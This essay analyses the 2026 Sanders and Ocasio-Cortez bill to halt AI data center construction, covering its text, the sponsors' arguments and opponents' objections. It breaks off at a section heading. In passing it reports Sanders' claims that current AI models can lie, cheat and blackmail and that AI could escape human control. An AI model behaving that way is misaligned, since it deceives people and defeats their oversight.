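# Sanders' and Ocasio-Cortez's case for a moratorium on AI data centers, March 2026

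## The press conference and the bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act at a news conference at the Capitol on March 25, 2026. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, the computing sites where they train and run AI models, until Congress passes a set of protections against the harms of AI. Neither chamber has passed the bill.

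Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, is the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Ocasio-Cortez is a Democratic representative from New York, and the two are among the best-known politicians on the American left. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the written announcement from Sanders's office, describes the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The pause was meant to make AI products safe, ensure that workers gain as well as owners, and prevent higher utility bills and harm to communities or the environment. At the news conference, the two also spoke about lonely teenagers, online privacy, fake images of politicians and the chance that AI could escape human control, according to Noor in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce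 bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

Sanders wants to slow AI itself by blocking the construction of data centers. He told The Washington Post that slowing the technology would give Congress time to debate rules for it (*Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A construction ban might slow AI because of how companies make and run it.

### What an AI data center does

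An AI model is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a computer sets those numbers by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and changing the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Running the model means using the finished numbers to respond to a request. One response takes a tiny fraction of the work that training took, but requests continue for as long as people use the model. The computing power used for both training and running a model is usually called "compute".

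Training a leading model takes a great deal of computation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech to the Senate on February 25, Sanders (2026) said that the most advanced models would soon need an octillion calculations, a 1 followed by 27 zeros. No single machine could finish that many in a useful time, so companies mount thousands of specialized chips in tall metal cabinets called racks and wire the racks together to work on one task. The chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat. Fans can cool ordinary servers, but densely packed AI chips often need liquid piped directly to them.

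A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to Daly (2026) in *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*. An American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average, so 100,000 homes draw roughly 120 megawatts. The largest projects use far more. Sanders told the Senate that the site Meta is building in Louisiana would use as much electricity as 1.2 million homes.

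A company that wants much more compute has to install more chips, either in a new building or in an upgraded old one, and the bill targets both.

### Which sites the bill covers

The bill's official text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is short and opens with findings, which are not legally binding. The findings are mostly quotations, with ten entries of warnings and predictions about AI and six in which scientists and company heads call for regulation or a pause. The operative part begins with a definition.

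The bill defines an "artificial intelligence data center" as all the buildings, equipment and other stationary items, including server racks, on one site or on connected sites under common ownership or control. A site can qualify in two ways, one of which is that its operators develop or run AI models there "at scale". This test has no minimum size, and the bill does not define "at scale", so an agency or a court would have to. It is therefore unclear whether the halt would cover a two-megawatt university cluster that trains sizeable models.

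The other way in is by power and equipment. A site qualifies if its rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either of two features:

- the ability to deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack;
- a cooling system that circulates liquid to individual components or submerges the hardware in liquid.

Racks of ordinary business servers usually draw less than 20 kilowatts, and racks of AI chips often draw several times more, so the equipment test is a rough proxy for AI work. But a large liquid-cooled site that runs weather simulations and no AI models would also meet it. The bill's term is broader than the everyday one because it can cover small sites that do AI work and large sites that do none.

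Summaries of the bill have tended to lose the distinction between its two tests. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) described a halt on data centers "with a power demand of 20 megawatts (MW) or more", which treats one of the tests as a minimum for all data centers. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, keeps the two tests separate, but it includes the sentence "A moratorium is hereby imposed", which does not appear in the bill.

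Under the bill, construction or upgrading "may not commence or proceed" from the day it becomes law. The word "proceed" means that projects already under way must stop, and there is no exception for half-finished buildings. The bill does not define "upgrading". Because it counts equipment and racks as part of a data center, replacing old chips with faster ones would probably be covered, while replacing a broken fan probably would not, though the text could be read either way.

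Existing data centers could keep training models and answering requests with the machines they have, and the bill does not forbid companies from using them to train more powerful models or from releasing those models. The bill also sets no fine for violating the moratorium. The closest thing to a penalty is that the Secretary of Energy could make future permits conditional on compliance.

### What would end the halt

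The bill halts the building of AI data centers until Congress enacts one or more further laws that "ensure" a list of protections its sponsors want, but it does not create those protections itself.

The first condition for lifting the moratorium applies to AI products, wherever their makers run them. The federal government would have to review and approve each product before release to ensure it is safe and effective and does not threaten the health and well-being of working families, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity". This would resemble the approval of new drugs, although the bill does not name an agency, a test or a standard of proof.

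Another condition is that the economic gains of AI and robotics must benefit workers, not only the owners of large technology companies. The bill calls for policies "to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence" and some way of sharing the companies' wealth with the people of the United States. Preventing displacement goes well beyond retraining or compensating those who lose their jobs. Congress would have to decide later how to share the wealth, whether through a tax, a public fund or something else.

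The remaining conditions apply to each data center that a company builds or upgrades once the halt is over:

- It must not raise consumers' utility or electricity bills.
- It must not worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities that it would affect must have the power to approve or reject it.
- It must receive no government subsidy for construction, upgrading or operation.
- It must create union jobs with strong labor standards, including prevailing wages (the going local rate for the trade), registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which are contracts with unions that set the terms for a whole construction project.

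These rules are strict if taken literally. The rule on utility bills has no threshold, so an increase of a few cents would break it. The climate rule has no threshold either, so a data center on a grid that still burns gas probably could not meet it without supplying its own clean power.

The moratorium would end only if the new laws met every condition and one of them contained a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Without that provision, the halt would continue even if Congress passed product approval, wealth sharing and all the site rules. The bill sets no expiry date or scheduled review, and it gives no official the power to declare the conditions met.

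Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office called the measure "a temporary prohibition" in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which fairly describes its purpose, but how long it lasted would depend entirely on Congress. The bill's findings quote a 2023 open letter in which more than a thousand technology leaders and researchers asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The bill would instead stop data center construction, and it sets no fixed term.

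The conditions are less binding than they look, because one Congress cannot bind the next. A later majority that disliked the halt could repeal it with an ordinary law and enact no protections. The conditions would still make the halt the default. As long as Congress did nothing, nobody could build, so companies that now gain from inaction would have a reason to want legislation.

### Reports and exports

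While the halt lasted, and afterwards too, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a report every quarter and publish it on the department's website. The reports would cover each AI data center one by one, including those already running. The required contents include:

- energy use, infrastructure needs and water use;
- greenhouse gas emissions on and off the site, with air measurements from its boundary;
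- wastewater, waste heat, cooling chemicals and noise;
- wages, benefits, and the number of temporary and permanent jobs;
- the financial vehicles behind the site, and any agreements on land, utilities or with government bodies.

Each entry must also include a certification that the data center has used no federal, state or local subsidy. The bill has a gap here, because the reports are supposed to include every site but there is no consequence for one that has already taken a subsidy. The secretary could check the information by issuing subpoenas, demanding written answers and sending inspectors.

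The bill's last section would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit the export of "computing infrastructure hardware" to any country without laws comparable to the conditions for lifting the moratorium, and to any person in such a country. The term covers semiconductors and practically everything that contains them, such as computers, networking equipment, and storage systems. The ban applies only to hardware bound for an AI data center or for training or deploying AI models at scale, so office laptops could still be exported. It also covers re-export, the sale of American hardware from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country.

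The standard is odd because the United States would not have the laws it demanded of other countries when the export ban took effect. The clause that ends the construction halt does not apply to the export section, which has no end point of its own. A country that never adopted comparable laws would therefore stay cut off even after American companies had started building again. In the joint announcement, Sanders's office presented the ban as a way to stop a global AI race, and Noor's report named China among the countries it would affect.

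### How the proposal reached Congress

The idea of a national moratorium came from environmental campaigners. Food & Water Watch, an American environmental group, called for one in October 2025. Mitch Jones, who runs its policy work, told The Washington Post that people mostly dismissed the idea out of hand. On December 8 the group sent Congress a letter backed by more than 230 organizations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) shows that the letter based its case on energy, water and utility costs.

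Sanders took up the demand eight days later, in a video on December 16, but on different grounds. He talked about billionaires, lost jobs and children who turn to AI for emotional support. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, noted that Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to back a national halt, and that he did not mention the climate.

Sanders combined the two lines of argument in February 2026. On February 23, after the mayor of Denver announced a halt there, he issued a statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*. In it he agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity costs, then warned of the loss of tens of millions of jobs and said that AI could escape human control. Two days later he gave the Senate speech with the octillion calculations, which covered much the same concerns at greater length and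 ended with a promise to introduce a bill soon. By the time he introduced it, more than 100 local communities had enacted their own halts, according to his office.

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 4214, on the day of the news conference, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Ocasio-Cortez introduced H.R. 9442, with the same operative sections, on June 24. The Washington Post had judged the legislation "all but certain to fail" before its sponsors presented it. On November 17, a group of House Democrats outside the Capitol was still asking Congress to pass it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

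## The sponsors' argument, from jobs to human survival

Sanders spoke first at the Capitol on March 25. He opened by telling reporters that AI and robotics would affect the economy, democracy, privacy, emotional well-being, the environment and "even our very survival as human beings on this planet", according to Associated Press' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). He then discussed these subjects in turn, starting with jobs and ending with survival. Ocasio-Cortez followed with a speech about layoffs, surveillance, political money and electricity bills. The two then took questions, and their answers revealed differences that had mostly not been apparent in their speeches.

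### Sanders: from jobs to survival

Sanders first had to show how large a change AI would bring, because Congress could leave an ordinary new product to existing laws. He cited Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and expects a revolution ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. He also cited the roughly $670 billion that four companies planned to spend on data centers in 2026. Spending on that scale was evidence that the companies took their own predictions seriously.

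Noor quoted Sanders as saying that Congress was "totally unprepared for the magnitude of the changes". Sanders thought voters were well ahead of their representatives. He cited a poll in which 79 percent of them worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, and 56 percent worried that they or a relative would lose a job within a year. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, his later article for The Wall Street Journal, cited a Quinnipiac poll in which only 5 percent of Americans thought AI development was being led by people and organizations who represented their interests.

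He explained this distrust by arguing that Elon Musk of xAI, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Larry Ellison of Oracle were investing in AI to become richer and more powerful, not to improve life for working families. He had put it a little more gently in his February speech to the Senate, when he asked whether concern for ordinary Americans was their motive and answered, "Maybe, but I don't think so" (Congressional Record, 2026). His case doesn't depend on the owners' character, because even a kind owner has a reason to replace workers if doing so saves money.

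Jobs took up the largest part of the speech. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*, Sanders quoted Musk, the Microsoft founder Bill Gates and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division. The U.S. Senate text of the bill includes their predictions in its findings. Musk expects that "AI and robots will replace all jobs", and Gates expects that humans "won't be needed for most things". Suleyman predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Sanders concluded from such forecasts that tens of millions of American workers could lose their current jobs.

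Sanders argued, most clearly in February, that AI could do both existing jobs and the new ones it creates. He was answering the usual objection that new technology also creates work. Under its charter, OpenAI aims for systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described AI as a general substitute for human labor. In the example Sanders gave the Senate, a truck driver who retrained as a programmer might find that the programming job had gone too.

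At the news conference, Sanders said that lost wages would also hurt public finances. Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programs for older Americans, depend heavily on taxes on wages, which people without work do not pay. He asked what would happen to the more than six million people who drive for a living, and to graduates looking for a first job. He drew a comparison with the 1990s, when business leaders and politicians of both parties promised that freer trade with Mexico and China would create millions of good jobs, but factories closed instead. The comparison gave his listeners an example of mass job loss and a reason to doubt reassuring forecasts from business leaders and politicians.

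The next concern was loneliness. In a poll by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of technology, 72 percent of American teenagers had used AI for companionship, and more than half did so regularly. Sanders feared that they would become more isolated during what he called a major mental health crisis. When a reporter later asked about his recorded conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, he admitted that he had easily begun to see it as a human being. He asked the room to imagine a struggling 13-year-old girl whose best friend was an AI. In his Senate speech, he had also linked loneliness to work, since many adults find purpose and company in their jobs.

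On privacy, he quoted Ellison's prediction that "citizens will be on their best behavior" because machines would constantly record and report what they did. If present trends continued, the record would include phone calls, texts, emails and browsing. His Wall Street Journal article makes the point better, arguing that companies have collected personal data for decades and AI now lets them analyze it at a new speed and scale. Much of people's privacy had depended on nobody having time to read everything.

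Sanders then turned to elections. Someone had already made a fake video of him selling rebates, and he joked that it had almost convinced him. He warned that a fake video of a candidate saying something outrageous the day before an election might convince many voters, with no time left for a correction. He argued that people can hardly make informed decisions if they cannot trust what they see and hear.

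The speech included only a couple of sentences on energy, water and fossil fuels. That is surprising in an argument for halting construction, because these harms come most directly from the data centers.

Sanders turned last to human survival. He conceded that some listeners would think the threat science fiction, then cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI. Hinton had warned that AI could soon surpass human intelligence and operate beyond human control. This part of the speech relied almost entirely on Hinton's authority, but Sanders had given the Senate reasons in February. He said that the people who build AI models do not fully understand how the models reach decisions, that existing models can already lie, cheat and even blackmail, and that later ones will be far more capable. A company that cannot explain or reliably control a system less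 intelligent than its staff has little reason for confidence about a more intelligent one.

Sanders ended with politics. President Donald Trump had named a technology council the same day that included Ellison, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and Sanders complained that it had no seats for workers, environmentalists or consumers. He presented his bill as an answer to the local halts on data centers and to the 2023 open letter in which Musk and others asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause by themselves.

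### Ocasio-Cortez: from layoffs to electricity bills

Ocasio-Cortez began with harm she said AI had already done. She told reporters that it was responsible for more than 54,000 layoffs in the previous year, which had affected industries, communities and families. She recalled that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had begged Congress to regulate his industry about three years earlier, and Congress had not done so. She also quoted his earlier remark that AI would probably end the world but would produce some great companies first. Altman had done his part by building the companies, she said, so Congress should now do its job and take care of people.

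Ocasio-Cortez was more concrete about surveillance than Sanders, who had relied on a prediction. She described agents of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, pointing phones at crowds and threatening to enter citizens in a database for exercising their right to protest. She accused Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the government, of mining Americans' personal information and passing it to the state. People also give up data when they take the subway, share a TikTok or talk to an Alexa speaker, and companies are using AI to make the collection "effortless", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

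In the written announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, she blamed these harms on "the absence of federal legislation to regulate AI". Explaining this absence in her speech, she said that even narrow bills, such as one against AI-generated sexual images of children, met resistance from the industry and from members of Congress. She said AI companies were paying for lobbyists and for super PACs, the political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, while Congress let billionaires regulate themselves in the name of innovation. Noor quotes her summary that the story of AI is "a story of corruption".

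Only after this did she reach the data centers. What the companies wanted now, she said, was "endless energy". Her argument about bills has several steps:

- A large data center needs an enormous amount of power.
- Utilities have to build expensive plants, lines and water systems to supply it.
- The technology companies do not pay the full cost of that infrastructure.
- The utilities therefore recover the rest from everyone else through higher bills.

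Ocasio-Cortez claimed that people living near data centers had seen their electricity bills rise by 267 percent in five years, from $80 to $294 a month. Noor traced the percentage to a Bloomberg analysis of power costs, not household bills, in some areas crowded with data centers. Ocasio-Cortez compared the increase with the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour and described people who skip meals or ration insulin to keep their power on. She said those people were subsidizing companies that intended to collect their data and replace them at work.

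Ocasio-Cortez closed by comparing AI with the internet, which Congress had left largely unregulated as it grew. Her bill would put "prosperity for the many over exorbitant profits for the very few", as quoted in Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal* (2026).

### The argument in numbered steps

The argument below is a rough reconstruction that fills in a few steps the sponsors barely stated. Neither sponsor presented it as a proof.

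1. AI will change work, politics and private life much faster than any earlier technology did.
2. A few very rich people control its development, and they gain from speed whether or not the public does.
3. AI already does serious harm to workers, children, privacy, elections, household budgets and the environment. It could soon do far worse, by causing mass unemployment or human extinction.
4. No federal law prevents these harms, and Congress needs time to write one.
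5. Companies need new data centers to go on developing AI at the present pace, so a halt on building would slow them down.
6. The harm that a delay could prevent is worse than the cost of the delay.
7. Congress should therefore halt the building of AI data centers until it has enacted protections.

The two speeches mostly gave evidence for the third and fourth steps of the argument, and very little for the fifth. The joint announcement says the bill would "slow down the development of AI", but neither sponsor explained at the news conference how much a construction halt would slow it, or how soon.

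They said little about the drawbacks of delay either. In his Wall Street Journal article, Sanders asks six times how the country can "rush forward" when AI threatens jobs, then human relationships, privacy, democracy, the environment and finally the human race. By repeating the question, he puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but he doesn't estimate what Americans would lose by waiting. The best support for his last point is probably that some of the harms, such as extinction, are permanent, while a company can still build a delayed data center later.

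The conclusion also follows if some of the harms in the third step are not real, as long as the others are serious enough together. A listener who thinks extinction is absurd may still be angry about electricity bills or worried about a daughter's first job.

### What joins the parts

The two speeches range from insulin to human extinction, and the sponsors connect these subjects through a single account of the cause. In the joint announcement, Sanders refuses to let "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future of the economy, democracy and humanity. On this view, lost jobs and lonely teenagers are part of the same problem because the people harmed had no say in the decision. The sponsors thus use the harms as evidence for a broader complaint about power, which would still hold if one or two of the harms turned out to be exaggerated.

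This account explains some harms better than others. A superintelligent system that escaped control would be just as dangerous if a university had built it. To connect that danger to profit, Sanders needs to argue from speed, since rival companies racing for profit have less time to make their systems safe. Hassabis has since given that argument some support. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, he described the laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be safer if they all slowed down, but each gains by releasing its product first. However, he blamed competition between companies and countries, whereas Sanders blames greedy billionaires, and a law that removed the billionaires would leave the rivalry between countries in place.

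A halt on data centers could affect all of the harms the sponsors describe. It would act directly on those from electricity and water use, because data centers consume both. It would affect jobs, surveillance and human survival only indirectly, by limiting the compute companies use to train and run their models.

Sanders said in remarks quoted by NOTUS that a moratorium would give the country "time to understand the risks, time to protect working families", and time to defend democracy and make the technology work for everyone. One measure could address so many different harms because it would only have to postpone them all while Congress wrote laws that might solve them.

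The bill lists those laws together as conditions for lifting the moratorium. The list covers most of the sponsors' complaints, though some fit awkwardly.

| Harm | Who raised it on March 25 | Condition that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Both | Policies to prevent displacement, and shared wealth |
| Children's attachment to AI | Both, Ocasio-Cortez only in an answer | Federal approval of AI products, for health and well-being |
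| Surveillance | Both | Federal approval, for privacy and civil rights |
| Deepfakes | Sanders on elections, Ocasio-Cortez on sexual images | Federal approval, though the bill does not name them |
| Electricity bills | Mainly Ocasio-Cortez | No increase in consumers' bills |
| Water, climate and pollution | Mainly Sanders, briefly | No harm to the climate or the environment |
| Industry money in politics | Both | None |
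| Human extinction | Sanders, with Ocasio-Cortez quoting Altman | Federal approval, for "the future of humanity" |

The bill leaves out one of the sponsors' concerns, political money, and would let building resume with the rules on political spending unchanged. Yet both sponsors treated this money as a main reason why Congress had failed to act. Sanders said that the industry was putting $150 million or more into campaigns and super PACs, and that a member who stood up to it could expect a $20 million advertising campaign in return. A day after the news conference, Ocasio-Cortez asked politicians, especially Democrats, to pledge not to take AI money, according to Fox News.

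Any one of the listed harms might be enough to justify starting the moratorium, but Congress would have to legislate on all the conditions to end it as the bill intends.

### Quoting the industry against itself

Sanders introduced his quotations by telling reporters to listen to the "tech oligarchs" and not to him or Ocasio-Cortez. Most politicians who propose to restrict an industry have to argue with its leaders about whether its products are dangerous, and Sanders tried to avoid that argument by quoting the leaders' own warnings. The quotations also protected him from the charge that he did not understand the technology, since he had told the Senate in February that he failed physics in college.

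The bill uses the same method. Six of its ten findings about the dangers of AI are wholly or mainly about AI replacing workers. The other four concern the scale of the change, surveillance, Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent" chance that AI wipes out humanity, and the electricity demand of Meta's Louisiana site. For five of the ten people named, the bill gives an estimate of their wealth in the same sentence as their prediction, such as $826.6 billion for Musk and $233 billion for Bezos.

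When the head of an AI company warns that his product may be dangerous, the warning deserves some weight because he risks inviting regulation and frightening customers. A prediction that AI will soon do all human work is different, because it is also what an investor would hope to hear. Hassabis made a similar complaint at Stanford, saying that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements and might have ulterior motives such as raising money.

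Sanders had anticipated the objection. He told the Senate that the industry's leaders might be exaggerating, or wrong about some details, but thought Congress should listen carefully anyway. That is reasonable, since a government would want a plan if there were even a modest chance that Musk or Amodei was right about jobs. But it doesn't make their forecasts good evidence about timing, and the argument for an immediate halt depends a good deal on timing. Hinton is a stronger witness for this purpose than Musk, because he left Google in 2023 and has no AI company to promote.

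According to the bill's findings, Hassabis would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, and Amodei favored trying to slow down on a similar condition. The sponsors kept those conditions in both the bill and the announcement, but neither man had endorsed a halt by one country alone.

### Ten times bigger and ten times faster

At the news conference, as in the Senate, Sanders extended Hassabis's forecast. He reasoned that if the AI revolution is ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster, it will have "100 times the impact". On those figures, the rate of change would be 100 times as high, but the total impact would be only ten times as large.

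Pace is the amount of change divided by the time it takes. Suppose that the Industrial Revolution brought 100 units of change over 100 years, which is 1 unit a year. A revolution ten times bigger would bring 1,000 units. If it took a tenth of the time, those 1,000 units would arrive in 10 years, at 100 units a year. The pace would be a hundred times greater, but the total would still be only ten times greater. In symbols, if the earlier revolution brought a change C in a time T, then:

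- total change from AI = 10C;
- pace of change from AI = 10C ÷ (T/10) = 100 × C/T.

This assumes that "ten times faster" means "in a tenth of the time". If it instead means that change accumulates at ten times the old pace, the larger revolution would last as long as the earlier one, and there would be no hundredfold difference. Hassabis means the first, since he expects the change to unfold "over a decade instead of a century", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

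Hassabis, like Sanders, multiplied speed by size. At Stanford he called the result "like a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution" and said that was probably an underestimate. *The four global forces breaking all the trends*, a 2015 paper from the consulting firm McKinsey's Global Institute, went much further. It describes global economic change as ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution and 300 times the scale, "or roughly 3,000 times the impact".

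The inputs are also rough. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Hassabis's August 2025 forecast as "maybe 10 times faster". Sanders dropped the "maybe". There is no agreed unit for the size of the Industrial Revolution, so "ten times bigger" is only an impression.

A hundredfold is fair in one sense. After the first ten years in the example, the Industrial Revolution would have brought 10 units of change and the AI revolution 1,000, so someone who lived through that decade would see a hundred times as much. And pace matters more than the total for much of what Sanders fears. If a working life lasts about 40 years, an occupation that shrinks over a century can lose its workers mostly through retirement. If it shrinks over a decade, only about a quarter of them will retire in time, and employers will have to dismiss many of the rest.

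The corrected claim supports his bill better than the original. A moratorium could spread the change over a longer period, but it could do little about an impact a hundred times too large. If a halt stretched the decade to 15 years, the 1,000 units would arrive at about 67 a year instead of 100. The total would stay the same, but Congress, schools and workers would have five more years to adapt.

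### Where the sponsors differ

Sanders uses "existential threat" to mean a threat to human survival. At the news conference he called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race". NOTUS applied the quote to data centers, though he was answering a question about AI. Ocasio-Cortez uses "existential" more loosely, for harms that can be severe without threatening human survival. Her statement in the joint announcement asks for protection from "the existential harm AI poses to our society" and lists ICE surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills.

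Ocasio-Cortez's own announcement in June went further in this direction. The joint announcement in March had said that federal approval of AI products would protect privacy, civil rights, families' health, and "the future of humanity". Her version replaced the last item with "long-term economic and social stability". It also left out the March description of the export ban as a way to stop a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet". Yet the House bill she introduced that day has the same findings and conditions for lifting the moratorium as the Senate bill, including "the future of humanity" and Hinton's estimate.

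The technology writer Paris Marx considers this a deep division. Marx (2026), in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, supports the moratorium but accuses Sanders of repeating AI companies' exaggerated claims about mass unemployment and human extinction. Ocasio-Cortez, in Marx's account, listens to experts and victims and concentrates on harms that people already suffer. In November 2025 she warned about chatbots driving users into delusion and about the damage if a financial bubble around AI burst. Sanders brushed aside a question about the bubble in March, saying the technology would change society "bubble or no bubble". By June, as Marx notes, he was proposing a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of large AI companies, which makes sense only if he expects the companies to be worth a great deal.

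Marx is right about the emphasis and, I think it fair to add, too neat about the division.

Ocasio-Cortez opened her speech with AI layoffs and later spoke of tens of millions of lost jobs, and Sanders spoke at length about deepfakes and lonely teenagers. Marx's wider case also depends on a low opinion of the technology, which the column compares to autocomplete. That opinion fits poorly with measurements Sanders cited to the Senate from the research group Model Evaluation & Threat Research, which show the length of tasks AI can complete doubling about every seven months.

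Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez answered differently when a reporter asked whether a moratorium would give China an advantage. Sanders replied that some Chinese scientists shared his fears, and that the two countries' leaders should meet before anyone created a technology that could destroy humanity. Ocasio-Cortez thought that protections for people would easily remedy the concern. She said that once companies were "on the up and up", supplying their own power, investing in infrastructure and no longer free-riding on the public, "then we can continue to develop and explore this technology".

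Gizmodo and Fox News both quoted that answer from the word "once", omitting her opening remark about protections, which made her demand look narrower than it was. Even in the full answer, she seems to expect AI development to continue under better terms. Sanders' condition is harder to meet, because Congress can check whether a company has paid for its power lines, but nobody yet knows how to show that a system more intelligent than its makers will stay under their control.

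In the last question of the day, a reporter asked why the sponsors did not simply require companies to pay for their own energy or produce it. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, had promised Trump much the same earlier that month. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported that they had agreed to build or buy new power generation for their data centers and to cover the cost of infrastructure upgrades.

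Ocasio-Cortez answered that energy was only one part of the problem. She asked whether people would be happy if electric bills stopped soaring but the country still lost tens of millions of jobs, or if their children became addicted to AI agents. Her earlier answer is best read as requiring companies to supply their own power without accepting that as enough. Sanders then returned to human survival. He said that some of the field's founders expected AI to become smarter than people within a few years, and that people might then lose control of it.

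A company that built its own power plant and paid for every new power line would fully address Ocasio-Cortez's complaint about electricity bills. But its models would still replace as many workers, as many teenagers would still use them as companions, and the models would be no easier to control. The company might even build faster if it no longer had to wait for a grid connection.

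## The opponents' case and the question of China

The bill's opponents came from both parties, and several of them agreed that AI needs rules. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, wanted "appropriate guardrails" but "without handing the win on AI to China". "A moratorium is China First," he wrote on X, as quoted by Fox News. He also endorsed a warning from Doug Burgum, Trump's interior secretary, that a halt would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China, as Daly reported. Burgum also called a halt "a complete capitulation" in The Washington Times (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, the world's largest data center market, said at an Axios event that a moratorium "would be idiocy" and "simply means China is going to move quicker", according to VTDigger.

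Fetterman held to this position through the summer. He called the New York governor's order pausing data centers a win for China. After Pennsylvania's governor also restricted data centers, Fetterman wrote in a post that "AI supremacy and energy dominance underpins our national security" (Washington Examiner, *Fetterman rejects data center and AI ‘doomsdaying’ after Shapiro executive order*).

The Trump administration shares Fetterman's view of China but is much less willing to accept guardrails. Influential White House advisers want the country to move ahead without limits, to bring about an economic revolution and stay ahead of China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Fetterman's argument is harder for the sponsors to answer, because he can agree that most of the harms in their speeches are real and still ask why Congress should not simply pass laws against those harms.

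In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, Hodan Omaar (2026) of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, proposes a different remedy for each harm. She argues that a Congress worried about safety would require tests of AI models, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and transparency. To lower electricity bills, it would change how utilities divide their costs, and to create jobs, it would build local industry around the investment. Omaar suspects that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez "started with the moratorium" and collected fears to support it. She also objects that Sanders calls the billionaires untrustworthy and then relies on their warnings. That objection is weaker than her list of remedies, since the billionaires' warnings of danger run against their own interest.

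The sponsors' best answer to the list is that a halt would pressure the industry. Congress could have passed any of these measures already, but it has not.

### Jobs, services and a halt with no end date

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, opposed the bill before its sponsors had presented it. The fullest statement from Cy McNeill, who runs the group's federal affairs, appeared in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. He said a halt would leave the internet short of capacity, slow essential services and destroy "hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs". He said it would also reduce local governments' tax revenue and raise costs for families and small businesses. By his figures, American data centers supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023.

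The figure of 4.7 million is a poor guide to the number of jobs that a halt would eliminate. It covers every data center in the country, and counts of jobs "supported" normally include those at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their wages. Existing data centers would stay open under the bill, so most of those jobs would remain. Construction jobs are at real risk because current projects would stop.

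McNeill's warning about "rationing access to digital services" is more persuasive. If demand kept growing, data center owners who could not install more chips would have to raise prices, turn customers away or find more efficient software. Ordinary computing, such as keeping hospital records, would also suffer if it ran at a site the bill covers.

Scarcity would also benefit some of the people Sanders attacks. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta already own huge amounts of compute, and a halt would stop newcomers from building their own. The big companies might then charge more for what they have. Neither sponsor addressed this in March, although it would conflict with the bill's opposition to oligarchs.

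The lack of an end date makes all of this worse for investors. A company can plan around a two-year halt, but it can't sensibly estimate the cost of one that lasts until Congress agrees on product approval, wealth sharing and union labor. TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, called the conditions for lifting the moratorium "functionally unachievable without global coordination". Taken literally, some of the conditions are unachievable even with global coordination. No law can ensure that AI displaces no workers, and nobody could prove that a new data center had left every utility bill unchanged, because nobody can know what the bills would have been without it.

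The objection is less serious legally, though, because Congress itself would judge whether its new laws were good enough, and no court or official would have to certify them before the halt ended. The problem is more likely to be political, since any group that disliked a compromise could point to a condition it failed to meet. The sponsors could reduce this problem by setting thresholds, such as a maximum rise in utility bills, and a date on which Congress must vote again.

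### What data center building adds to output

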